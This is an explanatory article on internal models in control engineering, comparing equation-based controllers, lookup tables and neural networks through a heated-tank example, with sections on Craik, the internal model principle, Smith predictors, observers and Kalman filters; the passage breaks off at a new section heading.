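# Working internal models in control engineering, compared with lookup tables and learned neural networks

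## What does a controller do, and where could a model sit in it?

Control engineering deals with keeping a physical system close to a desired behaviour despite outside disturbances. Room thermostats, cruise controls and autopilots all do this. The designer of such a device has to use some knowledge of the system, which can be stored as a description that the device calculates with, a stock of answers worked out in advance, or the numerical settings of a trained neural network. Engineers, philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about which of these deserve the name "internal model", and about whether good control is possible without one. The idea also appears outside engineering. The review *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens by quoting the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who viewed the nervous system as a calculating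 machine that parallels outside events.

### Plant, controller and feedback

In his Stanford lecture notes *Feedback control systems*, Boyd calls the system under control the "plant". A sensor measures the quantity that matters, and an actuator, such as a heater or a motor, acts on the plant. The controller turns the sensor's measurements into commands for the actuator. Disturbances are outside influences that the controller does not set, such as gusts of wind on an aircraft or bumps under a car.

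Boyd's worked example is a plate with an electric heater. In a 70°F room, each watt raises the plate's final temperature by one degree, so 80 watts should bring it to 150°F. A controller that sets the heater to 80 watts and takes no temperature readings works in open loop. It can't correct the temperature if the designer's figures are wrong. If the room cools to 65°F, the plate ends up 5 degrees too cold, and if each watt adds only 0.9 of a degree, it ends up 8 degrees too cold.

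Feedback means letting the measurement affect the command. Boyd adds a sensor and a rule that supplies 10 extra watts for every degree the plate is below its target. The remaining error is the open-loop error divided by 1 + αk, where α is the temperature rise per watt and k is the gain, here 10 watts per degree. In the cooler room, the shortfall drops from 5 degrees to about 0.45. The controller works without measuring the room's temperature because the plate's temperature already reflects it.

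Feedback can also cause problems, because the plant and the controller influence each other in a closed loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a textbook on feedback, warns that a badly chosen rule can make the whole loop unstable and that sensor errors affect the plant. An open-loop controller avoids the second problem because it doesn't use measurements of the plant's output.

The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how it will evolve. For a planet under gravity, the state must include velocity as well as position. The transition function is the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action taken. Machine-learning researchers call the rule that selects actions a "policy". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from the history of observations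 and actions, together with the task, to a probability for each possible action. The present state can replace the history if the environment is known and the agent can observe its full state, but the history matters when the observations omit part of the state.

### A heated tank

Take a tank of water with an electric heater in it. Let x be the water's temperature in degrees above the room and u the heater's power. Time runs in steps of, say, a minute, and the tank obeys

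x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 2 u(t).

In each step the water loses a fifth of its warmth to the room and gains two degrees for every unit of power. At the target temperature of 20, the tank loses 4 degrees a step and a power of 2 replaces them, so 2 is the steady power. The equation is the tank's transition function, and x is the tank's whole state, because the present temperature and the future heater settings determine every later temperature.

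In open loop, the controller sets the power to 2 and leaves it there. Starting cold, the water goes to 4, then 7.2, then about 9.8, and after ten steps it is near 17.9, slowly approaching the target. If somebody leaves the lid off, the water loses an extra degree each step, and the same setting brings it only to 15.

With an up-to-date sensor, feedback does much better. Let the controller add 0.4 units of power for each degree of shortfall:

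u = 2 + 0.4 (20 − x).

From cold, this gives a power of 10, which heats the water to 20 in one step. The command then drops back to 2. With the lid off, the water settles at 19 instead of 15. Boyd's formula gives the same answer. Each unit of power raises the water by ten degrees in the long run, and ten times 0.4 is 4, so the open-loop error of 5 shrinks by a factor of 1 + 4, to 1.

The tank's sensor, however, sits some way down the outlet pipe and reports the temperature from three steps earlier. Under the same rule, the controller keeps the heater at full power because it is still receiving cold readings while the water heats up. The water goes to 20, 36, 49 and 59 degrees before the first warm reading arrives. The heater then cuts out for so long that the water falls below 11 degrees, and the temperature keeps swinging. An engineer can stop the swings by lowering the gain from 0.4 to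 0.1. The water then overshoots to about 25 degrees and settles, but the controller corrects disturbances less well, so with the lid off the error is 2.5 degrees instead of 1.

A late reading doesn't reflect what the heater has done since the reading was taken. If the sensor shows 10 and the heater has been off for the last three steps, the water is now at about 5. If the heater has been running at 2 for those steps, the water is at about 15. These cases need very different commands, but a rule that uses only the reading would give the same command in both. A good controller for this tank therefore needs to store its last three commands and combine them with the reading.

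### An equation, a table and a network

One way is to put the tank's equation into the device and have the device run it. The controller starts from the old reading and applies the equation three times, once for each command it has sent since, to estimate the present temperature, x. It then solves the equation for the power that would make the next temperature 20. This is (20 − 0.8x)/2, or zero if that is negative, since a heater cannot cool. With a reading of 10 and three commands of 2, the successive estimates are 12, 13.6 and 14.88, and the next command is 4.05. This is the basic idea behind the predictors that engineers build for plants with delays.

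Alternatively, the engineer can do all these sums beforehand, on some other computer, and store only the results. A few rows of such a table would look like this:

| Reading (three steps old) | Power in each of the last three steps | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.95 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.05 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |

The device finds the matching row and sends its command. In the last row, the reading is exactly on target, but the right command is still to switch off because three steps at a power of 4 have already brought the water to nearly 30. The engineer needed that figure and the tank's equation only while filling in the rows, and the table contains neither.

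The remaining option is a neural network, a program made up of many small units, or neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple step such as replacing a negative sum with zero, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as letting the network process examples and, when it makes mistakes, adjusting the strengths of its connections, or weights, so that it does better. During training, the layers come to respond to patterns that no programmer specified. In an image network, the early layers may pick out edges and later ones faces. The list of numbers the network has computed at a given point between input and output is its latent state.

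A single neuron is enough for a plant as simple as the tank. It multiplies the reading and the last three powers, from oldest to newest, by weights of −0.2048, −0.512, −0.64 and −0.8, adds the results to a constant of 10, and replaces any negative total with zero. This produces every command in the table above. An engineer who trained the neuron on enough varied examples should end up with weights close to these. Although the weights do not look like a description of a tank, the total is 10 minus 0.4 times the water's present temperature, so somebody who knew the scale could calculate the temperature from it. A larger network trained on the same examples might hold the temperature in one of its internal numbers, spread over several, or perhaps in no convenient form.

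Researchers who train networks to predict their surroundings usually want the latent state to do more than this. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an encoder turns the observation o(t) into a latent state z(t), and a second learned part predicts z(t+1) from z(t) and the action. For the tank, an encoder that received only the latest reading would not be good enough, for the reason already given. Zhu's notation avoids this problem by computing the latent state from the whole history. It also uses a separate letter for the state of the world itself, which is useful because a network's latent state may leave out part of the real one or get it wrong. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sets stricter conditions for a latent world model: the latent state has to summarise more than the current observation, change over time in a way that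 helps predict what comes next, and reflect the consequences of actions. A network that only turns readings into commands also has a latent state, but nothing in its training guarantees that it meets the conditions for being called a latent world model.

Given the same reading and the same recent commands, the equation, a sufficiently fine table and the single neuron all produce the same power. None of them accounts for a missing lid, and with the lid off each leaves the water at about 17.

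### The designer's model and the device's

A thermostat can work with far less. Suppose it sets the tank's heater to a power of 4 when the reading falls below 18, switches it off when the reading rises above 22, and otherwise leaves it as it was. With an up-to-date sensor, the water swings between roughly 15 and 24, which may be acceptable for washing water. With the late sensor, it swings between about 8 and 32. The device contains only two thresholds and a switch that stays where it was last put, and people dispute whether even this amounts to a model of the tank.

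Few would dispute that the designer had a model. The designer had to know that the heater warms the water, or they might have wired the thermostat the wrong way round. They also had to check that the heater was strong enough. A heater with a maximum power of 1.5 can never bring this tank above 15, and a thermostat attached to it would leave it on permanently. The designer may have kept this knowledge in their head, in a notebook or in a simulation, but the installed thermostat runs without any of these.

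A designer can use a model to make a device without putting the model in the device. The controller that runs the tank's equation clearly contains a model, since the designer copied it into the machine. The feedback rule with the up-to-date sensor is harder to classify. It contains the numbers 2 and 0.4, but no equation for the tank. However, the designer chose 0.4 because it is 0.8 divided by 2, and chose the steady power to balance the heat loss at 20 degrees. Anyone who knew how the designer chose these values could work backwards from the rule to the tank's own 0.8 and 2. In a sense, then, the rule contains this information, although the device never uses it to work out what the tank will do.

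Bin and colleagues describe a controller in a general form, as a state and two rules. One rule updates the state as measurements come in, and the other computes the command from the state and the latest measurement. In the thermostat, the state is the position of a switch. In the device that runs the tank's equation, the state is the record of recent commands, and the equation is part of the rule that computes the next command. A model could be in the controller's state, in either rule, in some combination of these, or only in the designer's notebook.

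This leaves three questions. What must a part of a device do to count as a model of something else, and would a table of correct answers qualify? Does controlling a plant well require a model inside the controller, or only a competent designer? If the controller does contain a model, perhaps in the learned weights of a neural network, under what conditions can an outsider read it? Zhu remarks that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. Whether that is a discovery about policies or a broad use of the word "model" depends a good deal on the answer to the first question.

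## What makes something a working model?

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, approached this question through machines that people already used for prediction. He split prediction into three steps. To find out whether a bridge will bear a train before it is built, an engineer translates the bridge and the train into numbers, calculates other numbers from them, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge. A machine can go through the same steps with gear positions in place of numbers.

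Craik defined a model as any physical or chemical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". The model works in the same way as the process in whatever respects matter at the time, but it need not look like the process. It is useful because it is cheaper, faster or more convenient than the real thing. Shipbuilders tested the design of the liner *Queen Mary* on a small model in a tank because they could hardly experiment with full-sized ships. Craik thought that an animal with a small-scale model of the world in its head would benefit in the same way, since it could try out actions without suffering the consequences.

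One of Craik's examples was the anti-aircraft predictor. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so the gun has to point at where the aircraft will be. In one British design, the operators adjusted a telescope until the mechanism kept it on the aircraft by itself, and the machine used the telescope's rate of turning and the range to work out how far ahead to aim. The machine was in effect a model of an aircraft that keeps flying as it is. If the pilot turned while the shell was in the air, the prediction failed. Craik expected the likeness to break down somewhere in every working model, because a model is different from what it imitates.

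### How the tide predictor works

Craik's other main example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, whose workings Woodworth (2020), in *Tide prediction machines at the Liverpool Tidal Institute*, describes in detail. The height of the tide at a port is, to a good approximation, a sum of regular rises and falls:

h(t) = h₁ cos(ω₁t − g₁) + h₂ cos(ω₂t − g₂) + …

Each term is a "constituent" of the tide. Its speed ω comes from the motions of the sun and moon and is the same everywhere. Its size h and lag g differ from port to port, and tidal scientists worked them out from a record of the water level at each one, often covering a year or less.

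The machine has a crank for every constituent. A pin on the crank sits in the horizontal slot of a T-shaped piece that can only move up and down. As the crank turns, the pin slides along the slot and moves the T-piece so that its height follows a cosine. Each T-piece carries a pulley. A metal band runs from a fixed point round all the pulleys to a pen, so the pen's movement adds up the movements of the pulleys. In Kelvin's third machine, the pen moves by exactly twice their sum, according to the American Mathematical Society's *Fourier Analysis of Ocean Tides III*.

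To make a forecast, the operator sets each pin's distance from the centre of its crank to match h, sets its starting angle to match g and the date, and turns the main shaft. The pen then draws the tide on a moving strip of paper. The first machine, which had ten constituents, could draw a year of tides for one harbour in about four hours, according to the Science Museum Group's *William Thomson's Tide Predicting Machine, 1872*. (Thomson later became Lord Kelvin.)

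Gears connect every crank to the shaft, so turning the shaft moves them all, and the numbers of teeth give each crank its proper speed. If the operator advances the moon's main constituent by six hours, the sun's advances by six hours too, and the pen moves to the new total. The gears stand in for time, which passes at the same rate for every constituent, and the band for the water, in which the heights add. Because gears have whole numbers of teeth, the speeds are slightly wrong. The errors build up, so operators usually reset the machine for each year.

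An operator can also lengthen one pin to see how a larger constituent would change the high tides. But the machine can't show by itself what a new harbour wall would do, because none of its parts corresponds to a wall. Somebody would have to work out the constituents' new sizes and lags by other means before setting the pins.

### The commuting condition

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes the phrase "works in the same way" exact. The paper studies the internal model principle, a family of results about whether controllers must contain models. In the paper, a system consists of a set of states, a set of inputs and a transition function, called the update rule.

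Suppose first that there are no inputs. Let x be a state of the real system and μ a translation that gives the corresponding state of the model. The commuting condition is that, for every x,

μ(step_real(x)) = step_model(μ(x)).

A model works if translating the real system's state into a model state and then running the model for one step gives the same result as running the real system for one step and then translating. If this holds for every state, the results also match after any number of steps, so the model can run far ahead of the real system without going wrong.

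With inputs, there has to be a translation for those as well. Call it ν. It may depend on the real system's state as well as on the input i:

μ(step_real(x, i)) = step_model(μ(x), ν(x, i)).

Baltieri and colleagues call any pair of translations that meets this condition a map of systems. To count as a model, the map must also match every model state to at least one real state and, in each real state, match every model input to at least one real input. Several real states may correspond to the same model state, so the model can be simpler than the system.

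The tank of the previous section has only one temperature, which leaves little to simplify. Suppose, then, that the water is poorly mixed, with temperature a in the lower half and b in the upper half. In each step, each half loses a fifth of its warmth to the room and passes a tenth to the other half. The heater is at the bottom, where it has only half the water to warm, so each unit of power adds four degrees there:

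a(t+1) = 0.7 a(t) + 0.1 b(t) + 4 u(t)

b(t+1) = 0.1 a(t) + 0.7 b(t)

Let μ take the average of the two temperatures, m, and let ν leave the heater's power unchanged. The model is the old equation, m(t+1) = 0.8 m(t) + 2 u(t). If the lower half is at 30, the upper half at 10 and the power at 5, the real tank goes to 42 and 10, which average 26. Averaging first gives 20, from which the model predicts 16 + 10 = 26. If both halves start at 20, they go to 36 and 16, which also average 26. Adding the two equations and halving the result shows that the model's prediction always matches the tank's average. The model can leave out the difference between the halves because it has no effect on the next average.

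If μ keeps only the temperature of the upper half, as a sensor near the surface would measure it, no update rule can satisfy the condition. When the upper half is at 10 and the lower half is at 30, the upper half stays at 10, but when both are at 10, the upper half falls to 8. The model would have to update 10 to both 10 and 8.

Giving the model the lower half's temperature as an input makes the two sides agree, but only because the missing number comes from the real tank at every step. The requirement on inputs rules this out. The lower half has only one temperature at any given moment, whatever the heater does, so the tank's possible inputs don't cover all the inputs of such a model.

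Real models seldom meet the condition exactly. If the upper half lost three tenths of its warmth to the room instead of a fifth, the current average would no longer determine the next one. With the heater off, two halves at 10 would go to an average of 7.5, but a lower half at 20 and an upper half at 0, which also average 10, would go to 8. An engineer might well accept an error of half a degree. Williams (2018), in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a thesis that develops Craik's theory, treats accuracy as a matter of degree for this reason. How accurate a model needs to be depends on what people want to do with it.

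### Trivial models

The definition also lets in some models that are of no use to anybody. Hang a clock next to the tank, treat the two as one system, and let μ ignore the tank and keep the position of the clock's hands. The commuting condition holds, so the clock is a model of the tank and clock together. But the clock is no guide to the water, because the two have nothing to do with each other. Baltieri and colleagues call this a trivial model. It arises when the system's state splits into two parts, m and f, its inputs split into j and h, and each part updates without the other:

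step_real((m, f), (j, h)) = (step_model(m, j), step_rest(f, h)).

The problem here is that the parts are not connected to each other. Leaving out part of the state is harmless in itself. For example, the state of the tank and its outlet pipe includes the water temperature at each point along the pipe. A model that keeps only the tank's temperature leaves out the pipe, but the water in the pipe was in the tank a few steps ago, so anybody who follows the model can work out what the sensor is about to read.

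In the limiting case, even a brick meets the commuting condition. If we treat the brick as having a single state and translate every temperature of the tank into that state, both sides of the equation are always the same. The brick then qualifies as a model of the tank, or of anything else, without predicting anything of interest. So it matters which differences in the real system the translation preserves.

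### Looser tests

People sometimes say that a controller has a model of its surroundings if the two share mutual information, meaning that learning about one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a tank is equally likely to be hot or cold, and a lamp lights exactly when the tank is hot. The lamp carries one bit of information about the tank. If the lamp is wrong one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits.

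This test is too easy to pass. Mutual information is symmetric, so by this test the tank would be as much a model of the lamp as the lamp is of the tank. Mutual information also doesn't show what would happen if somebody interfered. Williams gives the example of a light switch and a bulb. You can usually tell the state of one from the state of the other, but breaking the bulb doesn't move the switch, and you couldn't learn that from the correlation alone.

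A working model can also fail this test. An engineer might start the tank's equation at an imaginary 60 degrees to find out how long an overheated tank would take to cool. With the heater off, the calculated temperature would drop below 20 degrees in five steps. The engineer is plainly using a model, even though its state during this calculation has no statistical connection with the water in the actual tank.

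A thermometer corresponds to the tank more closely than a lamp does, because each height of its liquid matches one temperature, and a greater height means a higher temperature. But height is its only quantity, and while the thermometer is in the water, the height changes only when the water's temperature does. It can't predict the tank's temperature, and warming the bulb with a match doesn't show how the tank would respond to a heater. Out of the water, a glass thermometer does change on its own as it cools towards room temperature. If it lost a fifth of its warmth every minute, it would be a good working model of the tank with the heater off.

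A street map has many parts, which are related to each other in the same way as the real places. Williams uses a map of Rochester, England, from which a visitor can work out that the cathedral is nearer to the station than another street is. The visitor can also use it to answer some "what if" questions, such as where a left turn would lead, but has to trace the movement with a finger or in the imagination. If a mapmaker redraws a bridge further upstream, the roads on the map stay where they were.

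Williams contrasts such maps with an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system. When one planet moves, the gears move the others in roughly the way the real ones move, so the orrery can start from many different arrangements and show what comes next. He adds that people can also use models that change over time to fill in an unknown quantity from known ones, or to work out how to get a result they want. The tank's equation can do both. If the water went from 10 to 12 in one step, the power must have been 2. If the water is at 10 and should be at 20 after the next step, the power has to be 6.

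### Newman's objection

Philosophers call something a structural representation if it represents its target by sharing a structure with it. *Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) adopts Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie's definition of a shared structure. Some objects in one system correspond to objects in the other, and some relations correspond too. Whenever one of these relations holds between objects in the first system, the corresponding relation holds between the corresponding objects in the second. The relations can be of different kinds, so distances on the ground may correspond to voltages in a circuit.

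The mathematician Max Newman had found a problem with relying on structure alone long before. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) replied to Bertrand Russell's claim that people can know only the structure of the external world. He illustrated shared structure with a diagram that has a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted. The diagram has the same structure as the group, although ink lines are nothing like acquaintance.

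He objects that such a match is always available. Given enough objects, anyone can define a relation between them with any structure they like by listing the pairs that count as related. For example, we could let five pebbles on a table stand for the tank's first five temperatures as it warms up, and stipulate that the second pebble "follows" the first, the third "follows" the second, and so on. The pebbles would then have the structure of a tank warming up, even though they do nothing. So if we know only that some relation with a certain structure exists among a set of things, we know almost nothing about them except how many there are.

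Newman concluded that claims about structure are informative only when they concern a definite relation, fixed in advance. *Structural Representation Again* (2013) builds on this by allowing only natural relations, in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, which excludes relations invented for the occasion. For a working model, the obvious relation is which state physically causes which. Each position of the tide predictor's gears causes the next, whereas the first pebble plays no part in producing the second. Craik had already required this when he insisted that the model be physical and work the way the process does.

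Even if a model's steps must be causal, the choice of translation is still open. Suppose the tank starts cold with its heater fixed at 2, so its temperature goes 0, 4, 7.2, 9.76 and so on, never repeating. A counter that adds one at every step can be matched to this run by translating the tank's first temperature into 0, its second into 1, and so on. The counter's steps are causal, and the commuting condition holds for this run. But whoever wrote the translation had to know all the temperatures already, because the counter only counts steps.

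A clever choice of labels can't make a counter match the tank when the heater's power can vary. A cold tank can then go to 2, 4 or 20 degrees in a single step, depending on the power. The counter doesn't respond to the power and goes to the same number each time, so all these temperatures have to share that number. Repeating this argument for later steps gives every temperature the tank can reach the same translation, which makes the counter no better a model than the brick. To match the tank under every heater setting, a device has to respond to the settings as the tank does.

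### Does the system use the likeness?

Baltieri and colleagues point out that a model in their sense is a map between descriptions that an outside theorist draws up, and need not be a mechanism inside anything. A controller could also run the tank's equation perfectly on a spare chip without using the results to choose its commands.

Philosophers have tried to close this gap by including the model's user in their accounts. Likeness doesn't settle even what a model is a model of, since any given thing resembles countless others. Robert Cummins therefore distinguished a representation from its target. Williams accordingly treats representation as a relation between a model, a target and something that uses the model to deal with the target. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Nicholas Shea describe the likeness as something a system can exploit, as when a walker's success depends on the map's resemblance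 to the town.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski give a causal account, in which a system exploits a structural likeness if changing the degree of likeness would change how well the system does its job. Their example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region where the joint activity of certain cells seems to reflect the layout of places. They imagine an experimenter who distorts this pattern in a rat that has learned a maze. If the rat relies on the likeness, it should get worse at finding food, and greater distortion should do more harm.

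Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the pattern in the rat's brain alone explains what the rat does, but not whether it succeeds. This is their answer to the objection that the pattern causes the behavior and its likeness to the maze contributes nothing. The tank gives a numerical example. The controller with the late sensor runs the tank's equation to estimate the present temperature. If the 0.8 in its equation is changed to 0.9, the water settles at about 14.9 degrees instead of 20. If the tank is then insulated so that the water really does keep nine tenths of its warmth each step, the altered controller holds it at 20, while the original one lets it rise to about 28.4. How well either number works for control therefore depends on whether it matches the tank.

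Thermostats are a harder case for this account. Many contain a metal strip that bends as the room warms, and its possible shapes correspond in order to the possible temperatures, so the strip also shares a structure with its target. The philosopher Alex Morgan concluded that structural representations are no different from mere detectors. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski disagree, and imagine a strip whose shape at 33°C is closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C. The thermostat would still work as long as each shape switched the furnace correctly, so it doesn't depend on the shared structure. They add that a detector only reacts, while a system with a structural representation is guided partly from within. A driver who follows satellite navigation through a strange city relies on what the device works out, whereas a local who turns left on seeing the church is reacting to a landmark.

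Artiga (2026) describes a continuing split between liberal views, on which detectors can be genuine representations, and stricter views that try to exclude them, partly to answer the charge that theories of representation count too many things as representations. For control engineering, the word "representation" matters less than whether a device has parts that it can run and whether its commands depend on the result of running them.

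Something can depend on a good match for its success without being a working model, as a key does when it fits its lock. The single neuron of the previous section had weights calculated from the same 0.8, and in the insulated tank it too would let the water settle at 28.4. The two devices differ in how an engineer corrects them. In the one that runs the equation, changing 0.8 to 0.9 alters every later estimate and the command that follows from them. In the neuron, the engineer has to change all four weights, to about −0.328, −0.729, −0.81 and −0.9, because changing one doesn't alter the others.

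## How do engineers use a working model inside a controller?

The controller for the tank with the late sensor runs the tank's equation because the sensor's readings are three steps old. Engineers also put models into controllers to filter out sensor noise, to work out quantities that no sensor measures, and to compare possible commands before sending one. In each case the controller calculates something it can't measure and acts on the result, so errors in the model can become errors in the commands.

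### Predicting across a delay

Let y(t) be the sensor's reading at step t, which is the water's temperature at step t−3. Written as a single formula, the controller's estimate of the present temperature, marked with a hat, is

x̂(t) = 0.512 y(t) + 1.28 u(t−3) + 1.6 u(t−2) + 2 u(t−1).

The reading has a weight of 0.512, or 0.8³, because the water keeps 0.8 of its warmth in each of the three steps since the measurement. Older commands have less weight than recent ones for the same reason. The formula for the command is still (20 − 0.8x̂)/2.

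If the tank starts at 0 with the heater off, the estimate is 0 and the command is 10, which heats the water to 20. At the next step the reading is still 0, but the command of 10 contributes 20 to the estimate, so the controller sends 2. Over the following two steps, the first command's contribution falls to 16 and then 12.8, and the newer commands of 2 make up the difference, so the estimate and the water both stay at 20. The rule that treated the old reading as current overheated the same tank to 59 degrees.

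This predictor starts again from the latest reading at every step. The textbook chapter *Predictive Control* describes another arrangement, which Smith proposed in 1957 and which engineers now call the Smith predictor. Here the model runs continuously alongside the plant and receives the same commands. If m is the model's temperature, then

m(t+1) = 0.8 m(t) + 2 u(t)

x̂(t) = m(t) + [y(t) − m(t−3)].

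The term in brackets is the difference between the delayed reading and the model's temperature three steps ago. If the model is perfect and nothing disturbs the tank, this term is zero, and an engineer can design the rest of the controller as if the sensor had no delay.

The two predictors behave differently when somebody leaves the lid off. The water starts at 20 degrees and loses an extra degree each step. Neither controller reacts until the first low reading arrives, when the water is already down to about 17. The controller whose predictor restarts from each reading then holds the water there, because the predictor's equation leaves out the extra heat lost since the reading. The controller with the Smith predictor raises the power to 2.4, and the water slowly recovers to 19. The Smith predictor's model doesn't include the open lid, so its temperature climbs to 24, but adding the mismatch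 of −5 gives the correct estimate of 19.

The drawback of this correction is that the model never restarts, so its old errors fade only if the plant's own deviations do. If the tank's model starts 10 degrees too cold, the gap shrinks by a fifth at each step, because the tank and the model both lose a fifth of their warmth. In a plant whose deviations grow by themselves, such as a pole balanced on its end, the gap would grow too. *Predictive Control* and *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) therefore rule out the basic Smith predictor for unstable plants.

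The Smith predictor can also be very sensitive to errors in the assumed delay. Suppose the tank's sensor is four steps late, but the model uses a delay of three. The water reaches 20 and stays there until the controller compares a sensor reading that is still cold with a model temperature that is already warm. It then responds as if the tank were cold and applies full power, which heats the water to 36. After that, the temperature never settles and mostly swings between about 17 and 30.

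*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) gives a condition that guarantees stability when the model's equation, its delay or both are wrong. Let E be the difference between the responses of the plant and the model to the same command, G the model without its delay and K the controller. The loop is stable if the size of

M = K E / (1 + K G)

stays below 1 at every frequency, provided that the plant and the model are stable and that K would stabilise the model without a delay. M describes how much an oscillation grows on one trip round the loop through the mismatch.

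For the tank, the worst case is a temperature that alternates between one degree above the target and one degree below it. If the model's delay is wrong by one step, it predicts +1 when the sensor reads −1, a mismatch of 2. The controller's response moves the water by 0.8 times that, or 1.6 degrees, and the oscillation can grow. With a gain of 0.1 instead of 0.4, M never exceeds 0.25 and the same delay error is harmless. The error is also harmless at the original gain with the predictor that restarts from each reading, because that predictor gives the late reading only about half the weight.

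In an example from *Predictive Control*, a plant takes one unit of time to cover about 63 percent of the way to a new level, and its delay is 2 units. The loop becomes unstable if the real delay is 27 percent longer than the model's. If the delay is 8 units, the loop becomes unstable when the real delay is only 7 percent longer.

The Smith predictor's model mainly helps when the target changes, because the controller can use its own commands at once but detects a disturbance only through the late sensor. The usual alternative is a PI controller, which responds to the present error and the running total of past errors. *Computer Aided Control System Design for Time Delay Systems using MATLAB* (2020) simulated both and found that the Smith predictor followed changes in the target faster and with less oscillation. It kept some of this advantage when the plant differed from the model. For disturbances,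 *Predictive Control* compares a simple, robust version of the Smith predictor with a conventional controller on plants dominated by their delay. With similar robustness, the total error after a disturbance is 2.4 units for the predictor and 2 for the conventional controller.

### Estimating what the sensor does not show

An observer is a model that runs alongside the plant and uses measurements to correct its estimate of the plant's state. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Observability and State Estimation* trace the usual design to David Luenberger's 1963 doctoral dissertation.

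The poorly mixed tank of the previous section shows what it can do. Suppose an up-to-date sensor measures only b, the temperature of the upper half. Since b alone doesn't determine the next reading, the observer also keeps an estimate of a, the temperature of the lower half. It runs both equations and adds a correction to each:

â(t+1) = 0.7 â(t) + 0.1 b̂(t) + 4 u(t) + L₁ [b(t) − b̂(t)]

b̂(t+1) = 0.1 â(t) + 0.7 b̂(t) + L₂ [b(t) − b̂(t)]

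Suppose the heater is off, the lower half is at 30 degrees and the upper half is at 10. The observer starts with both estimates at 10, so the first comparison shows no mismatch. One step later the real temperatures are 22 and 10, while the observer's estimates are 8 and 8. The sensor reads 2 degrees more than the observer predicted, so heat must be coming from below. With L₁ = 5 and L₂ = 1.4, the observer's estimates after the second step are 16.4 and 9.2, which exactly match the real temperatures, even though the sensor doesn't measure the lower half.

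Subtracting the observer's equations from the plant's shows why this works. The heater's power appears in both and cancels, leaving an equation for the errors alone. The University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* writes the continuous-time version with a matrix A − LC, where A describes the plant, C describes what the sensor measures and L holds the correction gains. The engineer chooses L so that the errors die out, but this isn't possible for every plant. If no heat passed between the halves, the lower temperature would not affect the readings, and no choice of L would make the error in its estimate fade faster than it would without correction.

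Large gains remove the error in the estimate quickly, but they also magnify sensor errors. With L₁ = 5, a reading that is one degree too high raises the estimate for the lower half by 5 degrees. Gains of 1 and 0.6 reduce that increase to one degree, but in the example above the lower estimate is still off by 8 degrees after two steps.

The Kalman filter chooses this gain from the sizes of the errors that the engineer expects. Take the well-mixed tank again, with a sensor that is up to date but noisy. Along with its estimate the filter keeps a variance P, the average squared error it expects the estimate to have. Let Q be the variance of the random disturbances in one step and R the variance of the sensor's errors. Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, divide each cycle into a prediction and a correction. For the tank, the prediction is

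x̂⁻ = 0.8 x̂ + 2u

P⁻ = 0.64 P + Q

and the correction, once the reading y arrives, is

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K (y − x̂⁻)

P = (1 − K) P⁻.

The 0.64 is 0.8 squared, because an error in the temperature shrinks along with the temperature. For plants with several state variables, matrices replace these numbers.

Suppose the estimate is 10 degrees with a variance of 4, so its typical error is 2 degrees. The heater runs at 4, Q is 1.44 and R is 1. The filter predicts 8 + 8 = 16 degrees, with a variance of 2.56 + 1.44 = 4. The sensor then reads 18. The gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 16 + 0.8 × 2 = 17.6, and its variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Its typical error is now about 0.9 degrees, compared with 2 for the prediction and 1 for the sensor. People often interpret the estimate and its variance together as a belief about the temperature.

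The variances don't depend on the readings. If Q and R stay constant, the gain settles at about 0.65 in this example, and the filter becomes an observer with a fixed gain. Welch and Bishop point out that an engineer can calculate the final gain beforehand.

Engineers can usually measure R by testing the sensor, but Q is harder to determine because it stands for everything the equation leaves out. An engineer with too much confidence in the tank's equation might set Q to 0.05. The gain would then settle near 0.1, and after somebody left the lid off, the estimate would stay about 3.2 degrees too high, compared with about half a degree at a gain of 0.65. Welch and Bishop say that even a poor model can give acceptable results if Q is large enough and the measurements are reliable. They also describe changing Q during use. For example, a system that tracks the head of someone wearing a virtual-reality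 display can lower Q while the person moves slowly and raise it when they move faster.

In *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*, Kalman and Bucy (1961) looked for the best linear estimate of a changing quantity from noisy measurements. They assumed that a known linear model, driven by random noise, generates the quantity. The best filter is then a copy of that model, corrected by the prediction error multiplied by a gain, so only the gain has to be calculated.

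A device can also produce the best estimate without running a copy of the model. Kalman and Bucy first define the estimate as a weighted combination of past measurements, then show that a running model can generate it. In the tank with a settled gain, the filter's estimate is 0.65 times the latest reading, plus 0.182 times the one before, plus 0.051 times the one before that, and so on, with similar weights for the commands. A device that stored the last few readings and commands and added them up with these weights would give almost the same answer. The running model stores less, since it needs only the previous estimate, and it also shows where each weight comes from.

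An observer can also handle the late sensor if the engineer models the water in the outlet pipe as part of the plant. This adds three temperatures to the tank model, each of which moves one place along the pipe at every step. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* develops the idea for continuous time. An exact delay would then need infinitely many state variables, so the paper's estimator contains a copy of the plant and an approximation of the delay. As the approximation approaches an exact copy, the delay's effect on the plant's response to commands disappears, as it does with a Smith predictor.

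For nonlinear plants, engineers often use the extended Kalman filter, which replaces the plant's equations at each step with a linear approximation near the current estimate. Welch and Bishop call this method ad hoc because the errors no longer follow the normal distribution that the original filter's probabilistic justification depends on.

### Comparing commands before sending one

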